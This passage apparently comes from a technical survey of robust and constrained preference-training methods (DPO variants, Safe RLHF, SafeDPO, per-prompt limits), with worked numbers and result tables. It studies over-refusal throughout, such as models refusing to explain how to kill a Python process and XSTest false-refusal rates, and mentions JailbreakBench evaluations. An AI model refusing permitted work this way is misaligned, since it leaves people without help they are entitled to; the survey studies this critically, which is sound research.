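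The methods in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) use a single dataset that mixes many people's preferences without recording who holds which, whereas GR-DPO needs a separate preference dataset for each group. Jian and Yang (2026) add in *TPO* that even with correct group labels, Group DRO allows only for changes in the mix of groups. It assumes that the prompts and preferences within each group stay as they were in training.

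### What each uncertainty set allows

Methods without groups usually let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$, called the radius, of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\big\{P \;:\; D(P,P_0)\le\rho\big\}.$$

One can picture an adversary who picks $P$ to maximize the loss. The adversary's options depend on how $D$ measures distance.

An invented dataset has ten preference pairs, each with weight 0.1. Eight are ordinary, including "How do I stop a Python process?", and each has a loss of 0.30. The ninth is the benign-sensitive question about how to gut a fish, with a loss of 1.30. The tenth is the harmful question about killing a neighbour, with a loss of 0.20. The average loss is 0.39.

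*Total variation* distance is the total weight moved from some examples to others. With a radius of 0.2, the worst-case shift moves all the weight from the harmful pair, and another 0.1 from the ordinary pairs, to the fish question. This raises the question's weight to 0.3 and the average loss to 0.60. The adversary always gives the moved weight to the single worst pair, even if other pairs are almost as bad.

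*KL divergence*, which the DPO derivation used to compare two models, can also compare two datasets. It makes extreme concentration expensive, so the adversary spreads the extra weight according to loss:

$$P(z)\;\propto\;P_0(z)\,\exp\big(\ell(\theta;z)/\tau\big).$$

A larger radius gives a smaller $\tau$ and more uneven weights. With $\tau=1$ (a radius of about 0.076), the fish question gets weight 0.23, each ordinary pair gets 0.09, and the harmful pair gets 0.08. The average loss is 0.53.

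Neither of these adversaries can use a prompt that is missing from the dataset. *Wasserstein* distance removes that limit. It multiplies the weight that moves by how far it moves, so the adversary can change the examples themselves if the changes are small. Suppose "How do I kill a Python process?" is 0.5 away from the version with "stop", and the model's loss on it is 1.30. Replacing the "stop" version with the "kill" version moves a weight of 0.1, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and raises the average loss from 0.39 to 0.49. A model trained against this set has to handle the word "kill" even though no question about Python in its data contains it.

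### WDPO, KLDPO and total-variation DPO

Xu and colleagues minimize the worst-case DPO loss over such a set, in a Wasserstein version (WDPO) and a KL version (KLDPO). In both, the uncertainty set covers the prompt, the two answers and the preference label together. They are mainly concerned with changes in preferences, as when most of the training data's labellers favour one answer and most later users favour the other.

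Solving the worst-case problem exactly is impractical for a large language model because the objective is non-convex and alternating between the adversary and the model can be unstable. Xu and colleagues therefore use approximations that fit into ordinary gradient descent. For a KL set, one such approximation could be to compute each pair's current loss and apply the exponential weights. For a small Wasserstein radius, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the inputs, so training favours models that behave similarly on similar inputs.

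For log-linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks as $O(n^{-1/4})$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Halving this error bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate common in statistics. The theorem also requires the data to be varied enough to determine the parameters.

In their largest experiments, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A reward model supplied the preferences, and the evaluation used different objectives from those in training. Ordinary DPO got worse when the training and evaluation rewards differed, and both robust methods did better than it did.

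Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus on changed prompts. They want a model to keep its performance when users ask about different things from the people in the training data. They use total variation, and their algorithm is a small change to standard training:

1. Draw a minibatch of preference pairs and compute the loss on each.
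2. Find the weights that make the batch's loss highest while staying within the radius of equal weights.
3. Update the model with those weights.

In a batch of 64 pairs with a radius of 0.1, the weight of the worst pair rises from 0.016 to 0.116, more than seven times its usual value. That helps if the pair contains a benign-sensitive question the model keeps refusing, but it does harm if a labeller marked the pair wrongly.

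For log-linear models, the robust DPO algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each using about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many steps and batches four times as large. Mandal and colleagues also made both stages of classical RLHF robust in the same way. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of feedback and tested them on two others. All three robust methods did better than their ordinary versions on the new data, most clearly in reasoning.

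### Treating only the labels as uncertain

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that these methods protect against too much. An adversary who can change the whole distribution may put weight on prompts or answers that rarely occur, and preparing for them slows learning on realistic ones. Developers control which prompts and answers they collect, and collecting more data reduces uncertainty about that part of the distribution. More data doesn't remove disagreement and inconsistency among labellers, so Kim and colleagues treat only the labels as uncertain.

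An earlier method, Dr. DPO, also focuses on the quality of the preference data and aims to limit the damage from mistaken or corrupted pairs. Kim and colleagues describe it as DPO with a KL uncertainty set. Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't address a change between training and use.

Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer to the second. This estimate could be the share of several labellers who chose the first answer, or a score from another language model. The adversary can move that probability by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, always against the answer the model being trained favours. Since the adversary changes only one number, a simple formula gives the exact worst case, and training takes almost no extra time.

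Suppose $\rho=0.25$ and eight of ten labellers want the model to answer a question. If the model already favours answering, DPO-PRO trains as if only 60% of labellers agreed. The ideal scaled margin $\beta h$ drops from $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ to $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If the labellers split five to five, the ideal margin is zero, so training doesn't push the model away from the reference model in either direction. If all ten agree, the adversary can't change anything and the loss is the same as in DPO.

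This is a sensible way to treat borderline prompts, but it does little for a neglected group. If labellers all agree that a model should explain how to kill a Python process, DPO-PRO gives that question no extra weight, however often the model refuses it. The same happens with datasets that record only one yes-or-no judgement per pair, unless the developer softens the labels by hand, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95.

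Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with some of the preferences reversed. They also tested it on a public health task in which a language model designs reward functions for allocating resources. DPO-PRO was more robust to noisy preferences than both ordinary DPO and earlier distributionally robust versions of DPO.

| Method | What it treats as uncertain | Changed prompts | Noisy or changed labels |
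|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Reliability of the recorded pairs | No | Yes, its main purpose |
| WDPO | Prompts, answers and labels together | Yes, including nearby new prompts | Yes, its main purpose is changed preferences |
| KLDPO | Prompts, answers and labels together | Only by reweighting recorded prompts | Yes, its main purpose is changed preferences |
| Total-variation DPO | Prompts, answers and labels together | Yes, its main purpose, by reweighting recorded prompts | Not its main purpose |
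| DPO-PRO | Labels | No | Yes, its main purpose |
| TPO | Groups, prompts and labels separately | Yes | Yes |

### TPO: groups, prompts and labels

Tri-level preference optimization (TPO) combines named groups with protection inside each group. Jian and Yang give each of three kinds of change its own radius, so a developer can allow a large change in one and a small change in another.

At the group level, the adversary can choose any mix of groups within a total-variation radius of the training mix. If that radius is large enough to allow every mix and the other two radii are zero, TPO becomes GR-DPO.

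At the prompt level, the adversary shifts a prompt's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, in whatever direction most increases the loss. The two answers and the label stay the same. Jian and Yang chose embeddings because the adversary can change them gradually, while words have to change one at a time. They acknowledge that such shifts may not capture every way real prompts vary.

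At the label level, the adversary can reverse each preference with a probability of up to $\rho_S$. Reversing a label changes the loss on the pair by exactly $\beta h$, so the adversary does it only when the model favours the recorded winner. The worst-case loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\rho_S\max(\beta h,\,0).$$

Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but this loss has a lowest point at a finite one:

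$$\beta h^{*}=\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}\qquad\text{for } 0<\rho_S<\tfrac12.$$

The target is 4.6 for $\rho_S=0.01$, 2.2 for $\rho_S=0.1$, and zero for $\rho_S\geq 0.5$. With $\rho_S=0.1$, the loss is 0.33 at the target and rises to 0.51 if the model overshoots to $\beta h=5$. Ordinary DPO would have a loss of 0.007 at that point. The formula also allows a different radius for each group, so a developer could set a lower target for groups where labellers often disagree.

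Each training step first shifts the prompt embeddings, then raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and then updates the model. Jian and Yang prove a convergence rate close to $n^{-1/4}$ for log-linear models, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group. Sorting data into more groups therefore weakens the guarantee even if the total amount of data stays the same.

Their main experiment used short social media posts that expressed sadness, joy, love, anger or fear. A language model completed the opening words of each post, and a reward model chose the winning and losing completions, mostly by how much fear they expressed. Jian and Yang then formed six groups with K-means, an algorithm that clusters examples with similar embeddings. The groups were unrelated to safety or refusals.

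In training, the six groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the data. The test for group shift gave them equal shares. A second test replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, and a third scored completions mainly for anger instead of fear. The combined test made all three changes. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly in its worst group, averaged over three runs.

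| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B: group shift | Qwen2.5-0.5B: synonyms | Qwen2.5-0.5B: combined | LLaMA-3.2-1B: group shift | LLaMA-3.2-1B: synonyms | LLaMA-3.2-1B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.15 | 76.98 | 76.40 | 83.44 | 85.43 | 82.61 |
| Dr. DPO | 77.06 | 76.84 | 75.22 | 79.87 | 80.98 | 79.13 |
| WDPO | 78.90 | 82.20 | 78.76 | 80.86 | 85.82 | 81.16 |
| TPO, groups only | 76.76 | 78.28 | 76.11 | 83.39 | 85.86 | 82.90 |
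| TPO, all three levels | 81.65 | 82.56 | 79.94 | 83.50 | 86.70 | 83.19 |

The group-only version barely differed from DPO under group shift: it was 0.61 points better on Qwen and 0.05 points worse on LLaMA, both less than the variation between runs. Full TPO gained 5.5 points on Qwen. Most of that gain seems to come from shifting the prompts, since a version with only prompt-level protection reached 80.43. A developer who wants to help the worst group might therefore do better to train for small changes in prompts than to reweight groups.

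However, this is weak evidence against GR-DPO, because the experiment limited how far the adversary could shift the group weights. The largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, but the change from the training mix to equal shares has a total-variation distance of 0.317, so the uncertainty set did not contain the shift they tested. A radius of 0.2 would still let the smallest group's weight rise from 3% to 23%, so the group-only version could have helped that group considerably. But Jian and Yang chose the radius by average accuracy on validation data with the same uneven mix as the training data, which gives little reason to choose a large radius. GR-DPO has no such limit, and the results table has no separate entry for it.

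Full TPO's advantage also depended on the model. On the LLaMA model in the table, it beat DPO's worst-group accuracy under group shift by only 0.06 points. In further tests on models with 3 billion parameters, the gain was 3.9 points for Qwen and 6.2 for LLaMA. WDPO's results were similarly uneven. It scored 2.8 points above DPO on the small Qwen model and 2.6 points below it on the small LLaMA model.

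Jian and Yang also reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels. When they chose the labels at random, a method designed for random errors did best. When they reversed the labels of the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low error rates, and TPO with only label-level protection did best at high rates. DPO and three robust methods had average scores within one point of each other on a general set of benchmarks, so robustness reduced general ability little. Using all three levels of protection added about 15 minutes to one training run, and the protection against prompt shifts took about 10 of those minutes.

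### Training for the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is another way to protect a minority without naming it. CVaR at 10% is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. Any set of prompts that makes up at least a tenth of the data has an average loss no higher than the CVaR, whatever its members have in common.

XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are divided equally among ten types. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of them, so its CVaR at 10% was 16 out of 25, or 64%, while its average refusal rate was 6.4%. Lowering the CVaR below 52% would have required fewer refusals of questions about fictional characters, without anyone having to identify that type. But the CVaR would also have been 64% if the 16 refusals had been spread evenly over all ten types, so we can't tell from it whether a model is failing a particular kind of user.

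Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, use CVaR in preference training set up as a game. The model's answer competes with answers from an opponent, usually a copy of the model, and a judge estimates each answer's probability of winning. Standard training maximizes the average probability of winning. Horwitz and colleagues instead draw eight opposing answers and give more weight to those the model does badly against. CVaR at 25% uses only the worst two results. Their other measure, entropic risk, uses all eight but gives the bad ones more weight.

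They trained a small Gemma model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A model won a comparison only if a judge preferred its answer and a separate model scored that answer as less harmful. The table gives the average win rate on the worst eighth of the prompts in each category. "Neutral" training maximizes the average, and in this experiment it used one opposing answer at a time.

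| Held-out prompts | Neutral | Entropic risk | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Helpfulness and safety labels conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Most severe harm | 57.2% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| Mild harm | 50.8% | 53.6% | 49.4% |

Entropic risk was ahead in every row. CVaR did better than neutral training on the random and conflicting prompts but slightly worse on both kinds of harmful prompt. These figures are uncertain by about 5 to 12 percentage points, so only the gaps on random prompts look large, and part of those gaps probably comes from using eight opposing answers instead of one. When Horwitz and colleagues also gave neutral training eight answers, it performed almost the same as risk-sensitive training on random prompts, but risk-sensitive training kept an advantage on the most severe prompts.

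Horwitz and colleagues also grouped the most severe prompts by type of harm. For each type, they divided each model's win rate on its worst quarter of prompts by its average win rate, so a ratio of 1 means the model did equally well on all prompts. The two risk-sensitive models had the highest ratios for mental manipulation, physical harm, privacy violation, human trafficking, sexual content and violence. The model without preference training and an existing game-trained model had ratios between 0.06 and 0.66 in these categories. The improvement wasn't limited to one kind of harm. But the ratio only measures consistency, so a model that won a fifth of its comparisons on every prompt would also score 1.

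These results are weak evidence about the balance between the two refusal errors. None of the win rates measures refusals of harmless requests, and a model could improve its safety score by refusing more often. The experiment also included a method labelled group DRO, which did somewhat worse than the risk-sensitive models. This method used fixed weights that rose with the severity of harm and had no adversary to adjust them, so the experiment did not test worst-group training.

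### Whether the set contains the right shift

Supporters of named groups can reply that a general uncertainty set may leave out the change that matters for refusals. In the dataset of 900 ordinary, 50 benign-sensitive and 50 harmful pairs, the two sensitive groups are small, so a realistic mix of prompts can be far from the dataset's mix. In the hospital from the previous section, half the prompts are ordinary and half are benign-sensitive. That mix is at a total-variation distance of 0.45 from the dataset, so a method with a radius of 0.2 gives no guarantee for it.

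A developer could raise the radius to 0.45, but the adversary could then put nearly half the weight on a single pair, perhaps a mislabelled one. This is the excessive caution that Kim and colleagues object to. Group DRO covers the hospital's mix and every other mix of the three groups without letting the adversary single out one pair within a group. It can do this because the developer has specified in advance which changes are plausible. But if users start asking many more questions about fictional characters, the change happens within the benign-sensitive group, and group DRO offers no protection.

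Wasserstein methods could cover new wordings within a group, but they assume that a small change to a prompt leaves the right answer the same. This assumption can fail for refusals, since "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" may lie close together but need opposite responses. If TPO's adversary shifts the first prompt towards the second, the helpful answer is still labeled as preferred. Shifting the second towards the first teaches the model to refuse the harmless question. A large enough radius would train the model to ignore the difference it most needs to learn. Jian and Yang's synonym test avoids this problem because swapping one word for a synonym rarely changes which completion should be preferred.

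## The case for constraints on harm

Robust methods reduce the largest loss, but they don't set a limit on harm. Supporters of a constrained objective want the developer to set that limit first and then make the model as helpful as possible within it. On this view, slightly better cover letters should never make up for usable advice on killing a neighbour, as they can when a developer adds helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights.

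### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Most work on this idea starts from Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how it separates the two aims. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores how helpful an answer is. A cost model $c(x,y)$ scores how harmful it is, with positive scores for unsafe answers and negative scores for safe ones. Labellers pick the more helpful answer in each pair, pick the more harmful one, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Training then aims for

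$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le C.$$

Both averages are over prompts and the model's own answers, and $C$ is the limit the developer chooses. Without the limit, this would be the ordinary RLHF objective.

Safe RLHF handles the limit through a Lagrangian, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda\ge 0$, called the multiplier:

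$$J(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-C\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the model at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ according to how far the average cost is from the limit:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-C)\big).$$

In an invented example, the model has only two possible answers to the question about killing a neighbour. Usable advice has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −1. The reference model gives each answer a 50% chance, $\beta$ is 1, the limit is 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.3. The table assumes training finds the best model for each value of $\lambda$.

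| Round | Multiplier | Chance of usable advice | Average cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 99.8% | 3.99 | +1.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 50.5% | 1.52 | +0.46 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 9.4% | −0.53 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 18.7% | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The multiplier rises for two rounds because the average cost is above the limit. It then falls because the penalty has become stricter than necessary, and settles at about 1.48, where the average cost is zero.

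A limit of zero on a learned cost score can allow a lot of harm. At that limit, the model still gives usable harmful advice one time in five, because four refusals at −1 cancel out one harmful answer at +4. To bring that down to 1%, the developer would need a limit of −0.95.

### Bringing the limit into DPO

Safe RLHF trains three models (reward, cost and language) and relies on reinforcement learning, which Liu and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and often unstable. For any fixed $\lambda$, the problem is ordinary RLHF with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, so DPO could replace reinforcement learning if it had pairs ranked by that reward. Labellers have instead ranked answers separately by helpfulness and by harm.

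Liu and colleagues' Constrained DPO creates the missing rankings with the reward and cost models. It computes a score, $r-\lambda c$, for both answers in each pair and draws a new winner with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda=0.4$ the scores are 2.2 and 1.4, so the first answer wins with probability 0.69. At $\lambda=1$ the scores are 1 and 2, so the second answer wins with probability 0.73. After relabelling the data, the method runs ordinary DPO and then updates $\lambda$.

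Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure can solve the original problem, because the objective is concave in the model's output probabilities. The proof doesn't cover the parameters of a neural network, where the objective is no longer concave.

They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and set the limit at zero. They then scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. Beaver-v1 is a model trained with Safe RLHF.

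| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

DPO produced the most helpful answers and the most harmful ones. Constrained DPO with $\lambda=0.4$ kept about two thirds of DPO's reward and met the limit on harm. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less controlled, because that model was trained from a different base model.

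The average cost of −0.58 also offers limited reassurance, because Liu and colleagues report a spread of 16.70 around it. If that is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses had a cost above zero, meaning the cost model classified them as unsafe. On the same assumptions, the figure for Beaver-v1 would be about 13%. The experiment did not measure refusals of harmless prompts.

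Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training separate reward and cost models. They first train a model $\pi_r$ with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs. As the DPO derivation showed, the preference margin of such a model, multiplied by $\beta$, estimates the difference in reward between two answers. They then train the final model on pairs ranked by harm. If $y_u$ is the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the safer one, the loss on a pair is

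$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\big[h_{\pi_r}(x,y_u,y_s)-h_{\pi}(x,y_u,y_s)\big]\Big).$$

The loss falls as the final model's preference for the harmful answer weakens relative to the helpfulness model's. If $\beta=0.1$, the helpfulness model has a margin of +20 in favour of the harmful answer, and the true difference in cost is 3, then the final model's ideal margin is $20-3\lambda/\beta$. Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 changes this margin from +5 to −10, so the ideal preference switches to the safer answer.

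Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the result falls short of the best possible reward and how far it exceeds the limit. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, their method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO did.

SafeDPO needs only one training stage and one model. It trains on pairs of answers, labeled with which answer people preferred and whether each is safe. According to Du and colleagues, it swaps the winner and the loser whenever the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs DPO. It also adds a safety margin $\Delta$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, making the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h-\Delta)$. At $\beta h=1$, the loss is 0.31 under ordinary DPO but 4.02 with $\Delta=5$, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers. *BSO* (2026) describes this margin as a heuristic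 that doesn't follow from the optimization problem.

| Method | Models to train | Labels it needs | How it limits harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, language model | More helpful answer; more harmful answer; whether each is safe | Adjustable multiplier |
| Constrained DPO | Reward model, cost model, language model | Same as Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier and relabelled pairs |
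| Primal-dual DPO | Helpfulness-trained model, final model | More helpful answer; more harmful answer | Adjustable multiplier |
| SafeDPO | Language model | Preferred answer; whether each is safe | Swapped labels and a fixed margin |

On refusal data, SafeDPO's margin only adds pressure to refuse. It applies to a clearly harmful prompt because the refusal is safe and the answer is unsafe. For the question about the Python process, the explanation and the refusal are both safe, so that pair gets no margin. Harmful prompts share many words with this question, and nothing balances the extra pressure they add.

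### A fixed penalty and a different measure of harm

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF has two weaknesses. The first is the multiplier, which needs constant adjustment and can make training unstable. They replace it with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d,\;0\big).$$

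They prove that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best model under that penalty has an average cost at most $\epsilon$ above the limit and at least as much reward as the best model that obeys the limit. For example, if the maximum reward is 10, their chosen penalty of 20 keeps the average cost at most 0.5 above the limit. The proof works only if the best model that obeys the limit has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the penalty must be twice as large.

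The theorem also assumes that training finds the best model, so its guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. Their listed settings include limits of −0.4 and −0.5, although their cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1. If the limits and scores are on the same scale, no model could meet either limit, and the penalty would always apply.

The second weakness is Safe RLHF's cost model, which Pandit and colleagues found reacted more to words than to meaning. Röttger and colleagues suspected the same fault in chat models that refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. The cost model gave a score of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to an answer that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. On 1,000 test answers, it flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

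Pandit and colleagues blame part of this on comparisons between answers. When one safe answer is slightly riskier than another, the comparison pushes the riskier answer's cost up, even though its safety label should keep that cost below zero. A set of $K$ answers has $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels. In a simplified example where every comparison involves the same two safe answers, a set of about five answers is enough to give one of those two a positive cost.

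Their cost model learns from safety labels alone. When trained on the same data as Safe RLHF's cost model, it wrongly flagged 22 of the 466 safe answers and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. For their main experiments, they trained it on 2,500 examples of their own, many of them harmless answers that contain alarming words.

Pandit and colleagues then tested both methods on JailbreakBench, which they describe as 200 prompts for getting harmful content out of a model, 20 in each of ten categories. People judged the responses. Certifiable Safe RLHF failed on 17 prompts (8.5%) and Safe RLHF on 86 (43.0%). The researchers separated the effects of their changes by training two more models.

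| Cost model | Training objective | Safe responses | Safe and helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new cost model improved safety slightly more than the fixed penalty did, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. The gain may not be as large against very different attacks, because Pandit and colleagues modelled about 200 of the prompts in their dataset on JailbreakBench.

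For both kinds of refusal error, the most useful evidence is their test on XSTest, where people again judged the responses.

| Method | Errors on 250 harmless prompts | Errors on 200 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 29 (11.6%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 25 (10.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |

Certifiable Safe RLHF more than halved harmful compliance without increasing errors on harmless prompts. Pandit and colleagues present those errors as false refusals, but their formula scores harmless prompts by how many of the responses people judged safe. A needless refusal is also safe, so the actual rates of false refusal could be higher.

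The results on harmless prompts are surprisingly close, given how many safe answers Safe RLHF's cost model flagged. Training with a cost model that flags safe answers because of certain words doesn't necessarily make a model refuse much more often, perhaps because the reward for helpfulness discourages refusals.

The penalty can still be too strong. When Pandit and colleagues raised it to 30, every response in the test fell within the safe range, but many became much less helpful. When the multiplier varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

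### Harm that an average can hide

Despite its name, Certifiable Safe RLHF limits only average harm. Pandit and colleagues chose this because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle. Du and colleagues also settle for an average. They start with a limit on the harm of every possible response, but relax it because the stricter problem is hard to solve with a neural network.

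An average over all prompts can hide harmful compliance. Suppose a harmful answer has a harm score of 1 and any other answer has a score of 0. On the dataset of 900 ordinary, 50 benign-sensitive and 50 harmful prompts, a model that complied with every harmful request would have an average score of 0.05, so a limit of 0.05 would permit it.

Averaging over harmful prompts alone removes this problem but can still hide a category with a high failure rate. The 8.5% failure rate of Certifiable Safe RLHF on JailbreakBench would satisfy a limit of 10%, but the model failed on 3 of the 20 prompts about harassment and discrimination (15%) and on 1 of 20 in each of four other categories. A single response changes a category's rate by five percentage points, so the developer would need more tests to know whether harassment was really worse.

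Lowering the average limit may not fix the bad category. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, point out that an average limit has one multiplier, which puts the same pressure on every prompt whether or not the model already handles it well. Training can then meet a stricter limit by improving further on easy prompts. When they trained a model to rank search results, tightening the average limit left a long tail of large violations.

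A limit on average harm also does not limit false refusals. A model that refuses everything scores low on harm, and only the helpfulness reward discourages this. If the helpfulness data contain few benign-sensitive prompts, the model can learn to meet the harm limit by refusing them, with little loss of average reward.

### Limits for each category and each prompt

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own constraint, with a safety margin that adapts during training. Yang, Nian and colleagues argue that most preference-based safety methods apply a single measure of safety uniformly to every pair, so the model looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. On the JailbreakBench categories, a method like Cat-DPO could push harder for safety on harassment prompts without adding the same pressure to prompts about expert advice.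 The developer has to name the categories beforehand, as in group DRO, and a margin for each kind of harm doesn't by itself limit refusals of harmless prompts.

Hounie and colleagues go further and set a limit for every training prompt. Their method also limits both refusal errors directly. They start with a model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that is helpful but answers harmful requests, and they look for the smallest change that meets two conditions:

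$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe prompts}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi(y_r\mid x)\ge\varepsilon_U\ \text{for every unsafe prompt},\qquad \pi(y_r\mid x)\le\varepsilon_H\ \text{for every safe prompt}.$$

Here $y_r$ is a standard refusal. The first condition sets a minimum for its probability on unsafe prompts, and the second sets a maximum on safe ones. The method needs only safe prompts with good answers and unsafe prompts with refusals, not preference pairs.

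Because long answers have tiny probabilities, Hounie and colleagues set the limits on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The values they list include a minimum of −0.24 on unsafe prompts and a maximum of −2 on safe ones. For a ten-token refusal, these limits mean a probability of at least 9% on an unsafe prompt and at most two in a billion on a safe one.

Each training prompt has its own multiplier. Suppose the refusal's average log-probability is −0.05 on a prompt about violence and −0.40 on a prompt about stalking. Their average, −0.225, meets a minimum of −0.24, so a method with one multiplier would ease the pressure to refuse on both prompts. With separate multipliers, the pressure eases on the violence prompt and grows on the stalking prompt.

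An ordinary Lagrangian may fail to solve the constrained problem for a neural network because the loss isn't convex. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term. If prompt $i$ misses its limit by $v_i$, its penalty is

$$\lambda_i v_i+\alpha v_i^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. They report that storing one multiplier for each prompt takes little memory and doesn't noticeably slow training.

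Strict limits on every prompt bring back a problem with worst-case methods. If a labeller has marked a harmless prompt as unsafe, its multiplier may keep growing as long as the model keeps answering it. Hounie and colleagues let each limit loosen, but add a penalty for doing so. A high penalty keeps the limits strict, while a low one lets the model violate the limits that would reduce its performance most.

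They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first trained to follow instructions. The unsafe prompts covered violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. They kept only examples on which all annotators agreed. GPT-5.1 judged the answers to ordinary instructions against those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of helpfulness.

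| Method | Win rate on ordinary instructions | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Harmless responses on a second safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, $\Delta=5$ | 32.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| SafeDPO, $\Delta=10$ | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average limit, looser | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, strict | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Limit on every prompt | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
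| Limit on every prompt, relaxed | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |

At nearly the same refusal rate, a separate limit on each prompt lowered the win rate by 5 points, while the strict average limit lowered it by about 9. The average violation across the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with separate limits, compared with 0.31 with the average limit. SafeDPO did much worse on both helpfulness and refusals.

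Hounie and colleagues attribute the lower win rate of the model trained with an average limit to its greater drift from the starting model, but their figures for that drift conflict. One table lists its KL divergence as 5, while another lists 0.17, close to the 0.15 for the model trained with limits on every prompt. The per-prompt limits' advantage of about 4 points in win rate may be real, but the explanation is uncertain.

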